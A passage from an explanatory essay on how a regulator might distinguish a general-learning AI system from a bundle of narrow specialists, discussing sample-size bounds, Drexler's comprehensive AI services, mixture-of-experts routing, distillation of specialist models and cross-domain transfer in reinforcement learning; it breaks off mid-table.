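questions. Only 2ᵇ programs are *b* bits long, so a short program needs fewer questions. For a program of 1,000 bits, with ε at 10% and δ at 1%, about 7,000 are enough. A table that simply stores the answers to those 7,000 questions is at least 7,000 bits long, and for a program of that length the tester would need almost 49,000. If the developers add the extra answers to the table, the requirement rises again. The table can keep getting perfect scores forever without giving the tester this assurance.

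The theorem assumes that later questions come from the same source as the earlier ones, which Aaronson considers its most serious drawback. He compares the learner it describes to a student who crams for an exam with last year's problems. Perfect scores in 40 domains can support a prediction about further questions in those domains, but not about questions in an untested domain such as pipe-organ repair.

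The other limit is the size of today's models. Choi puts a large language model at about 10¹² parameters, and at 16 bits each the formula would require roughly a hundred trillion questions. Such a model may well generalize, but this theorem cannot establish that from a test of realistic length. Large size is not in itself a sign of memorization, since, as Choi points out, a system that covers many domains needs a long description.

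### Forty domains and 780 pairs

None of these arguments rules out System A. Each of its specialists can handle new cases in its own domain, so it is not a table, and 40 programs are far fewer than 10¹⁵⁰⁰ stored conversations. Every extra remark multiplies the number of conversations Block's programmers have to write down, while every extra domain adds only one specialist to A. Step 2 of Descartes's argument is plausible for all the occasions of life, but it is plainly false for a list of 50 domains that a tester takes one at a time.

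A published list also breaks a condition of Shieber's argument, that the judge must choose questions at random from the whole range and keep them secret. In what Shieber calls a "cooked demo", the judge asks only about topics the programmers have prepared for, so the machine may look impressive without showing anything about its general abilities.

The regulator could instead draw 50 domains at random from a catalogue of 1,000. A product with 40 specialists would pass about two of the 50 on average. By Shieber's formula, a system competent in less than half of the catalogue would have less than a 5% chance of passing more than 75% of the draw. A high score would be good evidence that the system covers at least 500 domains. It would still not show whether the developers had covered them one by one, but doing so would now require hundreds of specialists.

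The numbers rise much faster when a task can draw on several domains at once. Forty domains give 40 × 39 ÷ 2, or 780, pairs and 40 × 39 × 38 ÷ 6, or 9,880, triples:

| Domains in one task | Combinations among 40 domains |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40 |
| 2 | 780 |
| 3 | 9,880 |
| 4 | 91,390 |
| Any number | about 1.1 trillion |

The license for a new solvent needed both contract law and organic chemistry, which are one of the 780 pairs. If A's developers had to build a separate component for each domain, pair and triple, they would need 10,700 components. With 80 domains, they would need more than 85,000.

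The difficulty is smaller than these figures suggest, because many combinations correspond to no task anyone wants done, and a better router could handle some of the others by splitting the task. Suppose that only 5% of the pairs and triples need their own component, because knowledge from one domain changes what counts as a good answer in another. That still leaves 39 pairs and 494 triples, more than thirteen times the number of specialists in A. In another respect the figures are too low, since two domains can combine in many ways. For example, a component for solvent licenses would not help much with a lawsuit over a contaminated drug.

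Open-ended combinations of domains are therefore the closest a domain test comes to the endless variety of conversation. Choi notes that a single question combining domains in a way Block's machine does not cover would expose it. A regulator can conclude little from one failure by a real product, because a general learner will also fail at some combinations, as people do. Success across many combinations that the tester chose after the developers had finished would be hard to explain unless the system can combine its knowledge in new ways. Later sections describe tests of this kind.

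### What the next forty domains cost

A regulator can also compare breadth with its price. To use invented figures, suppose that each specialist costs its developers 1 unit of money, data and computing power. A general learner costs 30 units before it has learned any of the domains, and 0.25 units for each one after that. For *n* domains, the bundle costs *n* units and the learner costs 30 + 0.25*n*:

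| Domains | Cost of the bundle | Cost of the learner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 32.5 |
| 30 | 30 | 37.5 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 80 | 80 | 50 |
| 500 | 500 | 155 |

At 40 domains, A and B have the same count and have used the same total resources, so neither figure distinguishes them. The next 40 domains would require 40 units of resources for A and only 10 for B.

Given these costs, a company that wanted only the cheapest option would use a bundle to pass the imaginary regulator's threshold of 30 domains, but would build a general learner to cover 80. If most companies behaved this way, a count of 80 would be strong evidence of a general learner.

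The learner becomes cheaper than the specialists once the number of domains exceeds its starting cost divided by what it saves on each domain, here 30 ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 40. If the price of a specialist fell to 0.5 units, this threshold would rise to 120 domains. If specialists still cost 1 unit but the learner's starting cost were 300, it would be 400. No count is high enough for every market, and a count that was good evidence one year could become weak evidence the next if specialists became cheaper to build.

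The cost of adding domains can also mislead. A developer with a system specialized in contract law may be able to build one for property law cheaply by reusing the data and most of the training. A regulator would learn more from the cost of adding a domain unlike any the system already covers, but would need access to the developer's records to find it.

Breadth is informative when a regulator can compare it with the size of the system, the cost of extending it, or the number of combinations it can handle. In the example, the last ten domains cost A's developers 10 units and B's developers 2.5, a difference that the count of 40 doesn't show.

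## General capability assembled from narrow services

System A can enter a new domain only when its developers build another specialist. If software built the specialists instead, the bundle could keep growing without the developers and would be harder to tell from a general learner. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described a version of this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019).

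Much writing about advanced AI at the time assumed that it would be a single agent that pursues goals in the world and improves itself. Drexler thought such an agent would be riskier than the alternatives and no more useful. He proposed thinking of AI as a growing range of services, meaning tasks that software performs for a client, such as translating a letter or designing a spacecraft. In time, these would include developing new services. He called the result comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. In his January 2019 workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he wrote that "comprehensive" in CAIS fills the role of "general" in AGI.

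### Learning and competence

People use "intelligent" to describe both a child who learns quickly and an expert who already performs well. The ambiguity matters little for people, who learn as they work. But Drexler imagines an expert who can no longer form long-term memories because of a drug or a neurological defect. The expert could still solve hard problems, and everyone would still recognize the solutions as intelligent. Drexler points out that the standard definitions of superintelligence also mention only performance. In 1966 I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, and a machine that had stopped learning could meet that definition.

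Software commonly separates learning from performing. A developer can train a model, freeze it and ship copies that perform tasks without learning anything new. The developer can also collect records from thousands of running copies, use them to train a better version in one place, and send it out as a download.

Chollet also separates skill from the ability to acquire it, but mainly to decide which should be called intelligence. Drexler is more interested in which systems engineers give each one to. If B's makers switched off its learning and sold copies, each copy would still pass 40 domains but never a 41st, while the original in the laboratory could keep learning.

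### Broad systems as coordinators of narrower ones

A chemical company needs organic chemists, accountants, mechanical engineers and people who can talk to customers. They can train at the same time, because most of what a chemist has to know doesn't depend on accounting. A manager has to coordinate them, but needs only a small part of what each specialist knows. Drexler expects broad AI systems to have the same structure, for the same reasons. He argues that a single model that did all the company's work would still have to contain these separate bodies of knowledge, and that outsiders would find them harder to see.

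The license for a new solvent is a partial exception, since a good answer must combine chemistry and contract law. Drexler's argument allows for this, because he says the specialists' fields have little mutual dependence rather than none. A coordinator could handle some of the overlap by passing questions between the specialists.

His argument was weaker when he wrote that it was difficult to imagine what it could even mean for one system to generalize across all human knowledge. Large language models such as GPT-5 have since made this much easier to imagine.

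### Matching a task to a service

A collection of services is useful only if each request reaches the right one. Drexler suggests a method that online shops already used to match customers with products:

1. The system gives every service a vector, which is a list of numbers, so that services for similar tasks have similar vectors.
2. When a request arrives, the system turns it into a vector of the same kind.
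3. It measures how nearly the request's vector points in the same direction as each service's vector.
4. It runs the service with the closest match.

A common measure for the third step is cosine similarity. For a request *q* and a service *k*, it is

$$\cos(q,k) = \frac{q \cdot k}{|q|\,|k|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results, and dividing by the bottom removes the effect of their lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

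Suppose, to use invented figures, that each vector has four numbers, for law, chemistry, woodwork and sound. The contract-law service is (1, 0, 0, 0), organic chemistry is (0, 1, 0, 0) and woodwork is (0, 0, 1, 0). A question about who must repair the wooden floors in a rented house is mostly law with a little woodwork, say (0.96, 0, 0.28, 0). The solvent license is (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0), and pipe-organ repair is (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8). These vectors all have a length of about 1, so the similarities are easy to work out:

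| Request | Contract law | Organic chemistry | Woodwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lease with wooden floors | 0.96 | 0 | 0.28 |
| License for a new solvent | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Pipe-organ repair | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |

The system sends the lease to the contract-law service. The solvent license matches two services equally well, and whichever one the system picks will lack half of the necessary knowledge. The closest service for the organ is woodwork, but it is a poor match. If the system accepts only matches of 0.9 or more, it will detect that no service suits the license or the organ.

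Real vectors have tens to thousands of numbers, which engineers do not label by subject. Developers would train the vectors for tasks and services together, and Drexler wants them to reflect the kind of output a client needs and how fast, as well as the subject. Searching the vectors takes little computation. He cites an algorithm that could find the 100 nearest matches among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds on one processor, and Alibaba was using it to recommend products on a scale of billions of items and customers. Making the vectors accurate is harder, and a service that is bad at leases but has the vector of a good one would still be sent leases to handle. Drexler treats the method as one candidate among several and says that his general picture would still hold if another worked better.

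### Tiles and gaps

In that picture, all possible tasks form a space in which similar tasks lie close together, and each service is a tile that covers part of it. A broad service is a large tile. The gaps are tasks for which nobody has developed a service yet.

Drexler argues that the breadth of individual services does not determine how many domains they cover together. Ten services that handle four domains each cover 40 domains in total if none overlap, and so do 40 services that handle one domain each. A developer who wants broad coverage can therefore broaden each service or add more services. For the same reason, a regulator who knows only that a system covers 40 domains cannot tell how many each service handles.

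With a fixed set of tiles, a request that falls into a gap fails. Drexler proposes a second layer of services that make new services. One of these might take a few examples of a new task and train a model for it, which is called metalearning. Drexler describes such a system as a broad tile that is slow on first use, because it needs data and computing power before it can answer. He imagines a third layer of automated research, still broader and more resource-intensive, which would search for new model designs, training methods and data when metalearning was not enough. This layer would also delegate most of its work to narrower services.

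### System C

System C consists of System A, with its 40 specialists and router, plus a service-development service that builds components for new tasks. In the regulator's test, C passes the same 40 domains as A and B because the regulator allows no time to build new components.

When a customer asks for help with a pipe organ, C's router finds no good match and passes the request to the builder. The builder gathers manuals and repair records, trains a forty-first specialist, tests it and adds it to the router's list, so a week later C can help with pipe organs.

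| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain count on the day of the test | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Response to a request about pipe organs | Refuses, or uses the nearest specialist | Studies and learns | Builds a new specialist |
| What is different afterward | Nothing | The model itself | The list of components |

There is a good case for calling C a general learner, because it has become competent in a domain that neither it nor its developers prepared for, which is all the definition requires. Drexler would agree, since he defines general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. He thinks it doesn't matter whether the new skill ends up in the component that developed it or in a separate program. People distinguish between learning to program and programming a machine because outside engineers can't directly modify a human brain. Drexler calls the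 corresponding distinction in software artificial.

There is also a good case for calling C a bundle. After a year it might have 60 specialists, each as narrow as the original 40, and its breadth would still be the sum of what they cover. The woodwork model would have learned nothing from the organ model. No single component could do what B does, and the builder might also be a specialist that can only build models.

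Both descriptions are accurate, but they apply to different systems. The router and the specialists are a bundle whose supplier keeps sending updates. If the builder is counted as part of the system, the whole is a general learner. Drexler notes that people speak of self-modification when new code automatically replaces the old and they find it convenient to count that process as part of the system. Convenience is a poor basis for a legal category, because a company could put the builder in a separate subsidiary and describe the rest as a fixed product, even though the customer would still see a new domain appear every week.

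The boundary can also be too wide. If it includes the engineers, even A becomes a general learner, and so does almost every other software product. A reasonable rule would count all the software that helps add domains, wherever it runs, and leave out the people. By that rule C is a general learner and A is not. Some cases would remain unclear, such as a builder that stops every few hours for an engineer to choose the data. A regulator would have to find out how much of the work the software does, and could not do so by testing the specialists.

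Calling C a general learner also assumes that its builder is open-ended. A builder that can only train models on written documents will never produce one that tunes an organ by ear. A builder that needs 10,000 repair records where B needs a few manuals learns much less efficiently in Chollet's sense. To extend the previous section's cost example to C, suppose the builder costs 20 units and halves the price of each further specialist to 0.5. C's developers have spent 60 units to reach the same 40 domains that cost the developers of A and B 40 units each. The next 40 domains would cost 40 units for A, 20 for C and 10 for B.

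### One base model for many services

Drexler published his report weeks before OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early large language model. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a retrospective from 2023, argues that he missed the importance of foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The report left the impression that companies would train a new model from scratch for every task in the economy, an approach that became extremely wasteful as models grew more expensive.

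The retrospective illustrates this with imaginary prices. Suppose automating any one task separately costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion to build and $1 billion to adapt to each task. The first task costs $1 trillion either way, but forty tasks would cost $40 trillion with separate models and only $1.039 trillion with a shared one. At those prices, hardly anyone would build System A. Few developers could afford the general model, so most services would be adapted from a handful of base models.

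Drexler's report leaves more room for this than the objection suggests. It says that a service close to a new task could be the starting point for fine-tuning, or training an existing model a little further on new material. The retrospective concludes that the core of Drexler's account may be right but needs updating. It still predicts that specialized systems will be common, because a broad model costs more to run. For example, a company that only needs translation can use a small model adapted for that purpose.

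Drexler revisited the report four years after publishing it and conceded a good deal. He wrote that he had envisioned specialized systems providing specialized services, but a single language model could translate, summarize, converse and write code. He also thought language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that putting broad abilities into one system would be more complicated than assembling services. He added that general models make specialization easier because developers can adapt them so easily.

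A product can therefore have 40 specialists and still differ greatly from System A. If its makers adapted all 40 from one base model, each specialist inherits broad knowledge, and adding a forty-first may take little extra work. A regulator would learn more by asking how the company made the specialists than by counting them.

In the discussion under the retrospective *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, one commenter argued that AI development could have led to a world of modular services but had instead produced "three big labs with three big foundation models". The commenter thought it misleading to speak of millions of separate AIs, because all the copies of GPT-4 shared the same memories and largely the same values. The retrospective's author agreed that GPT-4 was general and not very modular, and that this counted against Drexler, but replied that it still answered bounded requests, as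 a service does, and did not coordinate with its copies in pursuit of long-term goals. The author added that human assistants are versatile too, and employers still divide work among them.

The two sides were partly talking about different kinds of unity, one based on shared parameters and the other on shared goals. One set of learned parameters can run as a million separate services, while a hundred different models can work together toward one goal. Only shared parameters bear on whether a domain count reflects one broad ability or many narrow ones. How closely the systems cooperate matters more for the risks.

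### Whether integration beats assembly

Services can exchange only the information their interfaces allow. When System A's contract-law and chemistry models exchange information about the solvent license, each has to predict what information the other needs. System B doesn't have this problem, which may give it an advantage on such tasks.

*AI System-to-Model Innovation*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists several cases in which a single model replaced an assembled system. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go, combined two tasks in one network, calculating promising moves and judging who is winning. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which users ask a model to write out its reasoning, led to OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length. According to CSET, better models also let engineers build better systems around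 them.

Drexler replies that most of the advantages of integration are illusory. Merging the daily work of chemists and accountants would bring little benefit, and separate parts are easier to test, reuse and check against one another. This argument is convincing for routine work, and it explains why companies have departments. It is less convincing for the solvent license, and Drexler gives no measurements of how common such tasks are.

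Drexler may also have underestimated how much some customers would want an agent. *How and why to read Drexler on AI* lists when people might still want agents among the questions he leaves underexplored. For example, an owner who wants software to earn money with almost no supervision has a reason to prefer an agent to a set of services. In his own review, Drexler granted that language models had made general agents easier to build than he had expected, and that somebody would probably build them even with services available.

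Drexler still holds the main idea. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he writes that systems with many components have become dominant and that coordinating them has become a central task. He still separates learning from competence, since companies train a model and then deploy it in frozen form. His account of components fairly describes many products, but it does not restore the 2019 picture of narrow services, because the components may themselves be broad language models, each of which would pass many of the regulator's domains alone.

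### Products that route requests

A company that sells access to a large model has a reason to put a router in front of it, so that a simple question about opening hours can go to a smaller model and a difficult proof to the large one. IBM's *What are compound AI systems?* explains that handing some tasks to a less resource-hungry model or tool can be better than spending more computing power on a large model, and that several models together can sometimes work faster.

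Some routers, such as the one in GPT-5's "Auto" mode, sort requests by difficulty or cost. System A's router sorts them by subject, because each of its components can handle only one. If GPT-5's router sent every question to the slower of its two models, the product would be more expensive to run but would keep its breadth, whereas A would pass one domain instead of 40 if every question went to its contract-law model.

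A regulator with access to the product could turn off the router and test each component on all 50 domains. This would show whether any component is broad on its own or only the combination is. It would not show how a broad component became broad.

### What the experts in a network specialize in

Many large language models contain routers of another sort. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers of the network hold dozens of small networks side by side, which engineers call experts. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a router in the layer gives every expert a score, picks the few with the highest scores and adds up their outputs:

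$$y = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} g_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

Here *x* is the layer's input for one token, 𝒯 is the set of chosen experts, *E*ᵢ is the output of expert *i*, and *g*ᵢ is the weight the router gives it. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 128 experts in a layer and uses eight of them for each token. This saves computing power because most of the network is idle at any moment.

In a mixture-of-experts model, the router chooses experts separately for each token at each mixture-of-experts layer, so a question about a lease doesn't go to one expert. Developers train the router and the experts together without assigning a subject to any expert. The name can therefore mislead, because it suggests a small version of System A, with one expert for law and another for chemistry.

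In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for subject experts in three models. They sorted the questions of a well-known multiple-choice exam into nine domains, such as physics, humanities, and business and law, and compared the experts that each model relied on most in each domain. They measured overlap by dividing the number of experts that two domains share by the number that either domain uses. With eight experts per domain, sharing seven gives 7 ÷ 9, or 0.78, and sharing all eight gives 1. The overall figure was about 0.87 in all three models. Wang and colleagues call the experts that recur across domains a "standing committee". In their analysis, this group handles grammar and the structure of reasoning, while less prominent experts supply subject knowledge.

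These figures may exaggerate the overlap. Wang and colleagues normally recorded the router's choice at the last token of each question, where multiple-choice questions on different subjects may look much alike. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that a task's format affects which neurons, the small units that make up an expert, are most important. When they compared multiple-choice questions with ordinary text from the same broad category, only about 35% of the most important neurons were the same.

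If experts do not divide the work by subject, they may divide it by operation. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) had one language model read passages where an expert was especially active and describe that expert's job. A second model used the description to predict the expert's activity on new passages. The researchers labeled hundreds of experts this way and concluded that most perform quite specific operations. One might close brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics, without specializing in LaTeX as a whole.

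Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, think that even this overstates how specialized experts are. For each expert in a layer, they found the 20 text features that best predicted whether the router would choose it, then grouped all the features into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert on one subject should have all 20 features in one cluster. The average was 11.3 clusters in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in a smaller model, OLMoE. Random assignment would give about 16.6, so the experts have some coherence, but each handles many unrelated topics. The results may conflict less than they appear to, because an expert that performed one grammatical operation in texts on many topics could also have features in many clusters.

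Lasy and colleagues give two reasons why training might produce this arrangement. Topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other. Developers also penalize a model for overusing a few experts, because the others would go untrained. If a batch of training text is mostly about medicine, the penalty pushes the router to spread the medical tokens over all the experts, which makes a medical expert less likely to form. There are also far more fine-grained topics than experts, so some sharing is unavoidable.

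Individual neurons in these models do specialize by subject to some degree. Zhou and colleagues scored the neurons in six models by how much each contributed to the output on one kind of text, such as medicine, mathematics or computer code, and selected the top 6.25% in each layer. The selected neurons overlapped by 58–74% between two samples of the same kind of text, but by only 15–24% between samples of different kinds. Picking neurons at random would give an overlap of about 6%. The neurons for one subject are spread across many experts, which also contain neurons for other subjects. Some experts contain more than their share of a subject's neurons, and the router sends those experts between 4 and 26 percentage points more of the text on that subject than of other text. This explains how some earlier researchers could find experts that favored a subject while others found no clear division.

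A mixture-of-experts model with 128 experts per layer is not a bundle of 128 specialists. No component is dedicated to contract law, so nobody could remove one and sell it separately, as A's developers could with their contract-law model.

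## Breadth acquired through broad or domain-by-domain training

A regulator can show that System A is a bundle of narrow systems by turning off its router, but System D has no router. It is a single network that its developers trained in 40 domains until it passed each of them. Systems A, B and C pass the same 40 domains, and D fails the other ten.

Systems B and D are both single models, so looking for separate components will not tell them apart. They differ when a customer asks about pipe organs. D can read the same manuals as B, but its answers stay below the pass mark until its developers collect organ-repair tasks and train it on them.

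| | System A | System B | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain count | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| What answers a request | One of 40 specialists | One model | One of 40 specialists | One model |
| How it gains pipe-organ repair | Developers build a specialist | It studies | Its builder makes a specialist | Developers train it further |

Like B, D holds its knowledge of contract law and organic chemistry in one network, so it might spot the loophole in the solvent license. But if its developers only trained it on law and chemistry tasks separately, it may never have learned to use the two together.

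The cost of adding domains doesn't reliably identify D either. In the earlier cost example, suppose D's basic network costs 20 units and each domain adds 0.5. The first 40 domains would then cost 40 units in total, the same as for A and B. The next 40 would cost 20 units, compared with 40 for A and 10 for B, so new domains would be fairly cheap even though D never learns one by itself.

A pure D probably doesn't exist, since a real network that has learned 40 subjects will carry something over to the next. How much depends on how training produced its breadth.

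### What pretraining supplies

Much of a language model's breadth comes from pretraining, in which developers train a network to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Developers don't have to choose contract law as a goal, because the text already includes leases and law textbooks.

According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained a large model, V4-Pro, on 33 trillion tokens and a smaller one, V4-Flash, on 32 trillion. Before the specialist training that made the finished product, V4-Pro correctly answered 90.1% of questions on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and 92.6% of a set of grade-school math problems, with a few examples in the prompt.

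The two models also show that training on a subject is not enough if the network is too small to store the material. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and V4-Flash has 284 billion, but they trained on similar amounts of text. On a test of short factual questions, V4-Pro scored 55.2% and V4-Flash scored 30.1%. On a collection of reasoning tasks, they scored 87.5% and 86.9%. Both may be close to the reasoning test's ceiling, but the pattern fits Choi's distinction between a table, which grows with every entry, and a rule, which does not.

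Pretraining also affects what later training can achieve. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the base model for an earlier DeepSeek system had seen a lot of mathematics and code, so it could produce plausible solutions and further training could pick out the good ones. This method can't work in a subject where the base model never produces a plausible solution.

### Practice on tasks like the test

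A developer can raise a score more directly by training a model on the kind of task in the test. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" and distinguish it from training on the test data, which is cheating. For example, a developer can add thousands of multiple-choice law questions to the training material without breaking any rule, as long as none come from the bar exam. The model will still do better on the exam than one with equal legal knowledge but less training on multiple-choice questions.

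Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt plotted the MMLU scores of older and newer language models against the computing power used for pretraining. The newer models scored higher for the same computing power. But after the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same task-relevant data, old and new models followed the same curve.

High accuracy had also seemed to emerge only in large models, but once every model had been trained for the test, accuracy began to rise at a much smaller size. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that differences in this training can lead to wrong claims both about which model is better and about sudden new abilities. The models in this experiment are now old, but developers have even more reason to train models for a well-known test when a law depends on the score.

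A regulator could copy the adjustment by giving every system the same practice before counting domains. This would require permission to train the systems, which companies might refuse. The practice would remove an advantage that came from familiarity with the exam's format, but D would keep its 40 passes because its developers trained it in the subjects themselves.

### Environments built for training

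In reinforcement learning, a model receives a reward for each attempt at a task, and training makes better-rewarded behavior more likely. DeepSeek's method compares several answers to the same question. If one of four answers is correct and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25. The correct answer is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below, and training makes each answer more or less likely accordingly.

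A model needs somewhere to practice, so developers build environments, which are software settings where it can act and an automatic check can grade the result. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists the tasks that the company used to train the model as an agent:

| Kind of task | Number | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | Real search tools |
| Fixing problems in software | 24,667 | Real code |
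| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | Real coding tool |
| General tasks, such as planning a trip | 4,417 | Synthetic |

The total is 85,267 tasks. For the general ones, a software agent did most of the construction:

1. The agent received a category, such as travel planning, and collected data for it from the internet.
2. It wrote tools for consulting the data, such as a function that lists the hotels in a city.
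3. It wrote an easy task, a solution and a program to check solutions.
4. It made the task harder step by step, adding tools where necessary.

DeepSeek kept only the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 1,827 environments. In one of them, the model has to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel or restaurant. The price of the second night's hotel also limits what the traveler may spend on meals that day. Finding a plan that meets these constraints is hard, but a short program can check whether a proposed plan does.

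This method suits trip planning better than contract drafting, because no short program can check whether a contract is good. For tasks that are hard to check, *DeepSeek-V4* uses a model that grades answers against written criteria. This extends reinforcement learning to more domains, but the grading is less certain.

Automatic construction also brings D closer to System C. Suppose the agent could build an environment for any domain a customer asked about, and training then started automatically. If a regulator counts all the software that helps add domains as part of the system, the combined system would be a general learner. But as long as engineers decide what to build and when to train, D depends on them to add a forty-first domain.

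### Specialists distilled into one model

D's developers could train the network on contract law first and on organic chemistry afterward. But later training can overwrite what a network learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Several companies therefore train separate specialists at the same time and then transfer their abilities to a single model through distillation, which means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher.

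*DeepSeek-V3.2* describes the procedure as follows:

1. DeepSeek took one pretrained base model as the starting point for every specialist.
2. It trained specialists by reinforcement learning in six domains: mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agent tasks, coding as an agent and searching as an agent.
3. The specialists produced training data in their own domains.
4. DeepSeek trained the final model on this data, along with material for writing and general question answering.
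5. It gave the final model further reinforcement learning on a mixture of reasoning, agent and other tasks.

Models trained on the six specialists' data performed only slightly below the specialists. After further reinforcement learning, a single model effectively matched all six in their own domains.

For V4, DeepSeek kept the specialists but changed the way it combined them. Each specialist first learned from good examples in its domain and then went through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek replaced the mixed reinforcement learning of the last step with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and learns how its teachers would have continued at each point. The student therefore gets corrections for mistakes it actually makes. More than ten teachers took part. Training reduces this quantity:

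$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, D_{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\right)$$

Here π with the subscript θ stands for the student's probabilities for the next token, and π with the subscript *E*ᵢ for those of teacher *i*. *N* is the number of teachers and *w*ᵢ is the weight of each one. *D* with the subscript *KL* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

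$$D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_E) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_E(y)}$$

The sum runs over every token *y* that could come next, and the result is 0 when student and teacher agree completely. To use invented figures, suppose the student is answering a question about a lease and has written "The duty to repair the floor rests with the". It now has to choose the next word:

| Next word | Student before training | Contract-law teacher | Student after training |
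|---|---|---|---|
| landlord | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| tenant | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| any other word | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| **Divergence from the teacher** | **0.23** | | **0.03** |

The correction moves the student model's probabilities closer to the teacher's, but it includes no explanation of why the landlord must pay. After many such corrections, the student may have acquired the teacher's understanding of leases or only its habits of response.

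Other developers now use the same approach. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) names Qwen3.5-Omni as another model that learned from domain experts. *Motif 3* (2026) reports distilling seven specialists into one model, and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a student with twelve teachers. Both teams send each training prompt to a single teacher, chosen by the prompt's domain. System A needs a router for every customer question, whereas these two models need one only during training.

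This arrangement has a drawback for tasks that combine domains. If D's developers trained it this way, a prompt about the solvent license would go to either the law teacher or the chemistry teacher. Neither could produce the whole answer unless it retained enough of the other subject from pretraining.

Judged by a domain count, the specialists are narrow. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, each specialist was the best in its own domain and behind the others elsewhere. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* describes a specialist as too unbalanced to release by itself. The distilled model's scores would not show that it came from narrow specialists.

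Real models still differ from D. DeepSeek's specialists added skill in a few broad areas to a base that was already wide. DeepSeek's six domains did not include contract law or organic chemistry, so whatever V3.2 knows of those subjects came largely from pretraining and general question answering. *Neural Thickets* (2026) argues that specialists for many tasks lie close together around a pretrained model's parameters. Its proposed method tries random changes to the parameters and combines the predictions of the versions that improve. If random changes are enough to find a specialist, most of the specialist's skill must already have been in the base model.

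Training in some domains can also reduce a model's ability in others. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) notes that distillation can erode what a student model already knows. Nvidia dealt with this in Nemotron 3 Ultra by using an earlier version of the student as the teacher in areas that no specialist covered. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) describes a model that was first trained only on searching, then trained with teachers for math, code, logic and science to restore its broader competence. Developers would not need these measures if every skill drew on a single general ability that any training improved.

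A student can nevertheless surpass its teachers. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) found, in an experiment with four tasks, that ordinary distillation from several teachers soon approached the specialists' average score and then stopped improving. A new method, which also used the reward for each task, reached an average of 58.77, compared with 44.65 for the specialists and 47.68 for reinforcement learning on all four tasks together. The resulting student beat each specialist at that specialist's task. D could therefore be better than a bundle of the models that taught it. But the student had trained on all four tasks, so its success doesn't show that it could have learned a fifth more easily.

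### Training in one domain and testing in another

Transfer is improvement in one domain caused by training in another. Training a network in mathematics would improve only its mathematics if its skills were completely separate, but would improve all of them if they depended on one ability. Experiments with reinforcement learning have produced results between these extremes.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 in six domains. They took 3,000 examples from each domain and trained a separate copy of the model on each set, as well as one copy on all 18,000 examples. Then they tested every copy in all six domains:

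| Domain | Example of a task | Gained from training in other domains? |
|---|---|---|
| Math | Competition problems | Yes |
| Code | Writing a program that passes tests | Yes |
| Science | Questions from the web | Yes |
| Logic | Working out who lives in which house from clues | Needed its own training |
| Simulation | Predicting a program's output without running it | Needed its own training |
| Tables | Answering questions about figures in a table | Needed its own training |

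Practice at writing programs did not meaningfully help a model predict what a program would do.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the pattern to how often each domain appears in Qwen2.5's training text. Math, code and science are common there, so reinforcement learning in one of them may bring out knowledge the model already had in the others. Logic, simulation and table tasks are less common, so the model had to acquire those skills, which it did only by practicing them. Chollet's cipher example fits this explanation, since the models failed when the cipher used an uncommon shift.

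Familiarity is a plausible explanation, but the experiment cannot establish it, because Cheng and colleagues did not compare models pretrained on different amounts of logic. The domains also differ in other ways. For example, logic puzzles with many interlocking clues may have less in common with the other tasks. The finding is better supported as a description of Qwen2.5, since the 32-billion-parameter model showed much the same pattern as the 7-billion-parameter one.

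*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) tested a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and found wider transfer. One copy went through reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, and another on an equal mixture of mathematics and ordinary chat requests. A third copy studied worked solutions in mathematics, without reinforcement learning. The scores were these:

| Test | Before | Math only | Math and chat | Worked math solutions |
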